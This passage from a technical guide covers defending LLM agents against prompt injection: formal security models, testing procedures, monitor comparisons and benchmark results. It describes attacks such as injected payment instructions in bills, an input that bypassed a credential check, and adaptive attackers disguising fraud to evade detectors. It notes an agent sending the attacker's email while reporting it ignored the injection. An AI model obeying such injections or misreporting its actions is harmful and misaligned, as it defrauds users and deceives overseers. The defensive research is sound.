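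The fence theorem extends to relative integrity, but the fence can block legitimate work. In a banking task from AgentDojo, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. Revoking the payment tool when the agent reads the bill stops the attack but also prevents the agent from paying the bill. A list of permitted payees lets the agent pay the bill and blocks payments to anyone not on the list, although an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

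Checking leaks and actions separately can miss an attack that combines them. Dongol describes a support desk where the model decides whether a customer's email contains the right credential. If one email can make the model accept any customer, its sender can get anyone's order details. This agent passes both checks because the reference also confirms whether a credential is right, and an honest customer would receive the same reply. Relative robustness, a stricter property, requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. It rejects this agent because no single email to the reference could unlock two customers' orders.

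Real models make this mistake in recordings from an online game. One 18-character input got past the model at 43 accounts, which used 36 different access codes. Dongol selected those accounts because the input worked on them, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Using ordinary code to compare the credential fixes the support desk. Honest customers still get replies as long as the model extracts their credentials correctly.

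### Noninterference with written exceptions

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) keeps noninterference and requires the programmer to write any exceptions into the program. As in FIDES, labels for origin and secrecy follow the data. The proofs, verified by the proof checker Lean, cover any program in the paper's language, including agents that write and execute code while running.

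The proofs also apply directly to the interpreter that calls the language model, which leaves less room for the software to differ from its formal description. But the guarantee does not cover what an outsider can learn from whether a program finishes. The meeting assistant would need a written exception before it could send Alice's calendar, whereas under relative security that permission comes from the plan. The exception takes extra work to write, but it gives a reviewer a specific line to check.

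## Testing the protection and counting its cost

A security proof applies to a deployed agent only if the software meets the proof's assumptions. Testing can show where it doesn't, for example when a tool call bypasses the monitor or a rule permits more than its author intended. Testing also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes, which a security proof doesn't establish.

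### Building a test from the threat model

Each test case combines a task the user might set, something an attacker wants, and a place where that attacker can write. For the email assistant, the task could be to send today's schedule to the boss. The attacker wants the boss to receive a payment request, and can write the title of an invitation. Testers should put the attacker's text only in places the threat model lists as open to attackers. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticises the AgentDojo benchmark for placing attacks in the main text of a website whose owner is honest. In AgentDyn's own benchmark, the attacker can write only in a page's advertising banner.

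A full test has five steps:

1. Run every task without an attack, first without the defence and then with it. The drop in completed tasks is the defence's cost in utility.
2. Give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If it can't carry out that request, a failed attack is no evidence of protection.
3. Run the attacks without the defence to confirm that they work on this model.
4. Run them with the defence, and let the attacker revise the text after each failure.
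5. In every attacked run, record whether the attacker reached the goal and whether the agent still finished the user's task. Both can happen in the same run.

Skipping step 3 can make a useless defence look perfect. *Trident* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no defence, resisted every one of 909 attacks from AgentDojo.

Tests should judge whether an attack succeeded by what changed in the world, because a model can send the attacker's email and then generate a report that it ignored the injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo does this. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts for sent emails or transferred money. OpenAI advises keeping evidence of both what the agent attempted and what happened. Comparing the two shows how much of the protection comes from the monitor and how much from the model.

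### Four monitors and two real models

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured that gap in a study from November. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools read things such as emails and databases, and seven change something, for instance by deleting a file or adjusting an industrial machine. They compared four monitors:

- The allow-list permits only certain tools.
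- The naive argument check also inspects the values in each call.
- The hardened argument check does the same but copes better with disguised values, such as a forbidden file path written in another form.
- The task-bound monitor permits only the actions that the current task authorises, and restricts where confidential data can go.

The agents were two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each defence was tested on each model in 156 runs with an attack and 78 without. In the table, "proposed" means that the model produced the attacker's call, and "succeeded" means that the attacker's goal took effect. "Completed" is the share of tasks finished in the runs without an attack.

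| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: succeeded | 1.5B: completed | 7B: proposed | 7B: succeeded | 7B: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 50% | 86% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 59% | 55% | 55% | 100% |
| Warning, marking and detector | 12% | 10% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Allow-list | 63% | 42% | 78% | 88% | 67% | 99% |
| Naive argument check | 67% | 10% | 73% | 81% | 21% | 100% |
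| Hardened argument check | 67% | 9% | 68% | 81% | 22% | 95% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% | 1.3% | 71% | 84% | 7.7% | 99% |
| Task-bound monitor, marking and detector | 12% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the task-bound monitor in place, the two models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, but the monitor allowed it in only 1.3% and 7.7%. All 14 successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The monitor allowed the call because it used the right tool and file.

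With the task-bound monitor in place, only one task in 13 was vulnerable, so repeating these attacks cannot raise the average success rate above 1/13, or 7.7%. Attacks on the larger model had already reached that limit. Aljumaily and colleagues estimate that, with only a warning in the prompt, ten attempts with the best type of attack would succeed 91% of the time on the smaller model and 85% on the larger.

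The strict monitor's low rate partly results from the test's design, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. The monitor permits exactly the actions that the test counts as authorised, whereas in a real company somebody has to write that list and may get it wrong. The test also detects false reports only by an exact phrase, so it misses paraphrased ones.

The naive and hardened checks look equally good in the table because the models passed on the attacker's values undisguised. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore tested each monitor against 33 variants of the attacks, many with disguised values. The allow-list would have admitted 27, the naive check 18, the hardened check 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. A team that tested only with fixed attacks could easily have installed the naive check.

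The task-bound monitor did not reduce either model's utility. The larger model completed 99% of tasks with or without it, though with 78 runs the true difference could be about six points either way. The smaller model improved from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked unauthorised calls that the model made by itself. This is evidence against the claim that security always reduces utility, at least where someone can list a task's authorised actions in advance.

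The detector stack did better than the monitor on the larger model. It stopped every attack, including the false report, and the model still completed every task. But these were static attacks, which nobody had adapted to the detector. On the smaller model, the same stack let 10% of attacks through and lowered the share of tasks completed from 50% to 37%. A defender would have to test a detector again on each model.

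### What the study only simulated

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated two situations that their real runs did not cover: a model that obeys every injection and tries every variant, and a person who reviews the agent's requests. They scored the worst action in each run from 0 to 10.

With the fully obedient model, the task-bound monitor still prevented every severe action. The attacker had some success in 23% of runs, but the average harm was only 0.69 because the remaining attacks put false or misleading content in permitted messages and files. That average may understate the harm, since the scale rates the tool and not the content. A false report scores 3 even if operators rely on it to run a plant.

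Adding a reviewer behind the monitor, to check actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text, cut the remaining harm by more than half. A reviewer with no monitor failed completely, because the model could keep asking for approval until the reviewer made a mistake. Fatigue made the reviewer less effective in both setups, but with the monitor in place it increased only minor harm. When the reviewer worked alone, a fixed limit on approval requests per run restored some protection, with the software denying any requests beyond it. Tighter limits let fewer severe actions through but slightly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

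These results depend on an optimistic assumption about the reviewer, who at first misses only one bad request in ten. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers with the best prompt approved 24% of unsafe requests. The simulation also assumed that detectors wear down under repeated attack until they always fail, but the real runs on the larger model showed no sign of this. The simulation is reasonable evidence that a limit on requests helps, but not of how much it helps.

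### What the benchmarks measure

Few teams build their own tests, so most published figures come from shared benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the most widely used one, with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. The paper describes its attacks as relatively simple, and many later papers still use one fixed attack that came with the benchmark.

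AgentDyn has harder tasks than AgentDojo. Li and colleagues argue that a defence can score well on AgentDojo by sticking to its first plan and ignoring every instruction it finds, because the tasks rarely require it to change the plan or follow such an instruction.

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Attack cases | 629 | 560 |
| Average steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
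| Average number of tools available | 20 | 33 |
| Tasks that require a change of plan | 6 | 60 |
| Outside instructions the agent needs to follow | Rare | In every task |

*Trident* counts 20 data-dependent tasks in AgentDojo, compared with six here, presumably because it uses a looser definition. In an AgentDyn task, a shop's checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, with the login code arriving by email. An agent that refuses all instructions from web pages and emails cannot finish the purchase.

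*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks of both benchmarks but changes the attacker. A language model writes an injection, receives a count of how many times it worked, and revises it, for six rounds. The attacker is not told which defence is running. It is like a stranger who can count the payments that reach their account but cannot see the failed attempts.

Six rounds undid much of the protection from detectors. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent on AgentDojo's tasks, the success rate of attacks rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, a model that removes injected text. In one case the attacker presented the fraudulent payment details as ordinary entries in a bill. PIGuard looks for text that reads like an instruction, so it removed nothing and the agent made the payment.

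When Ma and colleagues gave the attacker the PIGuard detector's scores and the reason for each failure, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker began writing text that passed the detector but no longer worked on the agent. Testers should try several kinds of attacker, because the one with the most information may not be the most successful.

Defences that limit actions held up better. Attack success against DRIFT, which plans the agent's steps in advance and has a model judge any departure from the plan, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. AutoDojo reached 7.7% against Progent, which restricts tool calls. That was higher than any of the four earlier adaptive attacks with the same number of tries. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a separate preliminary test of Progent on an open model, in which a fixed attack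 reached 4.2% and an adaptive one 2.6%, from a sample of only three.

### Current figures for system-level defences

A system-level defence limits the agent from outside the model. *Trident* provides the broadest recent comparison of these defences and also introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, the agent has to read untrusted text to work out part of the plan. The comparison includes CaMeL, in which a model writes a program from the user's request and a monitor checks where each value in a call came from.

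The table gives results for GPT-4.1 with attacks written in advance. The attack success rates assume an attentive user who rejects any approval request that shows the attacker's call.

| Defence | AgentDojo: utility without attack | AgentDojo: utility under attack | AgentDojo: attack success | ReplanInject: utility under attack | ReplanInject: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
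| CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 46.0% | 0.7% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 64.0% | 1.4% | 35.4% | 11.9% |
| Trident | 68.0% | 64.0% | 0% | 54.2% | 0% |

When nobody is attacking, every defence in the table reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Under attack, agents protected by Progent or Trident complete more tasks than the undefended agent, because the injections divert the undefended agent from its work. If the user approves every request, attacks on ReplanInject succeed 4.1% of the time against Trident and 6.5% against FIDES. The rate against Progent ranges from 7.0% to 41.8%, depending on the model.

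*Trident* introduces both a defence and one of the tests used to rank it, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The ranking also changes with the model. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked ReplanInject runs, while Trident completed 64.4%. The figures for CaMeL vary even more. Aljumaily and colleagues cite the CaMeL paper's own result of 77% on AgentDojo, against 84% without the defence, a loss of seven points. In *Trident*'s test, which used a different model, the loss was 40 points.

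Trident also costs about ten times as much to run as an undefended agent on AgentDojo, at 12 cents a task, and requests approval about once every two attacked runs. The lost utility may shrink as models improve. Trident reports that, in a review of the records of 48 failed ReplanInject runs, only one run failed because the design had hidden necessary text. Nearly all the others failed because a model chose the wrong value or tool, misread the data or stopped early.

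ATrust, which decides at each step which outside text the agent may rely on, has the best published balance between protection and utility on AgentDyn. Zhang and Lu report that, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it lowered the success rate of AgentDyn's static attack from 50.19% to 3.61%. Without an attack, the agent completed 26 of the 60 tasks instead of 27 (43.33% instead of 45.00%), a difference that could easily be chance. With GPT-4o, ATrust increased token use by 9% to 16%. When an automated attacker adapted its text to ATrust, attack success rose to 8.26%.

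All these figures come from models well behind the current ones. Li and colleagues chose older models partly because newer ones have probably seen the standard attacks in training, and Trident made a similar choice. Using older models makes the defences easier to compare, but the results don't show how much protection each defence would add to a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether low costs survive on open-ended tasks

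Most system-level defences reduce utility more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced utility by at most seven points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed less than 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o, which completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defence, 30.0% with DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL.

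CaMeL and Progent do badly for different reasons. CaMeL fixes its program before it sees the checkout page, so it cannot add a login step. Its score of zero may exaggerate the problem, because CaMeL also needs policies written for each set of tools, and Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests for that reason. Progent can change its permissions during a task, but it makes mistakes when there are many tools to choose from. Over a long task, these mistakes accumulate until it blocks nearly everything useful.

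Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with AgentPI, their benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent finds. Some defences that control execution refused so early that the agent was unusable for complex tasks. The overhead of defences that control execution reached three times the normal resource use.

Vague requests make the conflict worse. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the static attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user gave every detail and in 87.5% when the user relied on a document to specify the action. Only four tasks are that vague, so the second figure is rough. Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% even on these vague tasks, but often by allowing only read-only tools, which makes an agent hard to misuse but also unable to do the jobs on a to-do list.

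A few defences keep most of their utility on open-ended tasks. Besides ATrust, Ma and colleagues name ROPE, which blocks any call containing a sensitive value that came from untrusted text. ROPE was the only defence to stop most static attacks on AgentDyn without a large loss of utility, though it shares a lead author with AutoDojo. Trident keeps much of its utility on ReplanInject by sending uncovered calls to the user.

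ATrust and Trident make a different trade-off, because part of their security depends on judgements that an attacker can try to influence rather than on fixed rules. ATrust relies on a small, specially trained model, and when Zhang and Lu replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose from 3.61% to 23.74%. Trident relies on people to reject bad requests.

### Changes that should reopen the threat model

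A test result applies to the agent as it was when tested. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, access to data, autonomy or a new environment. Changing the model or the users can matter as much.

| Change | Entry in the threat model to revise | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or an update that lets an old one write or send | What attackers can observe; breach | The new action in combination with every existing tool |
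| A new data source | What attackers can write | Attacks placed in that source |
| A wider permission, or fewer approvals | Breach | The worst action the agent can now complete alone |
| A new model | Any entry that relies on the model's behaviour | Utility and all attack success rates |
| A new place to run | Trusted components; exclusions | Isolation, and routes around the monitor |
| New users or vaguer requests | Task; attackers and goals | Tasks that leave the action to a document |

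Replacing the model affects some defences much more than others. In Aljumaily and colleagues' runs, a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference to the smaller model but cut the larger one's obedience from 86% to 55%. With the task-bound monitor in place, both models failed on the same single task, but at different rates. A team that relies on a monitor can keep the monitor's rules when it changes models, but it should repeat the tests, because a more capable model may use a permission in ways the old one never tried.

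Updates from outside suppliers are easy to miss because nobody in the company decided to make them. OpenAI advises teams to keep newly exposed actions switched off until the person responsible has reviewed them. But an update can also weaken the protection without adding an action. Suppose the email assistant may write only to people in the user's contacts, and the contacts service starts automatically adding the sender of every incoming message. The assistant's tools and permissions are the same as before, but any stranger can now become an approved recipient by sending one email.
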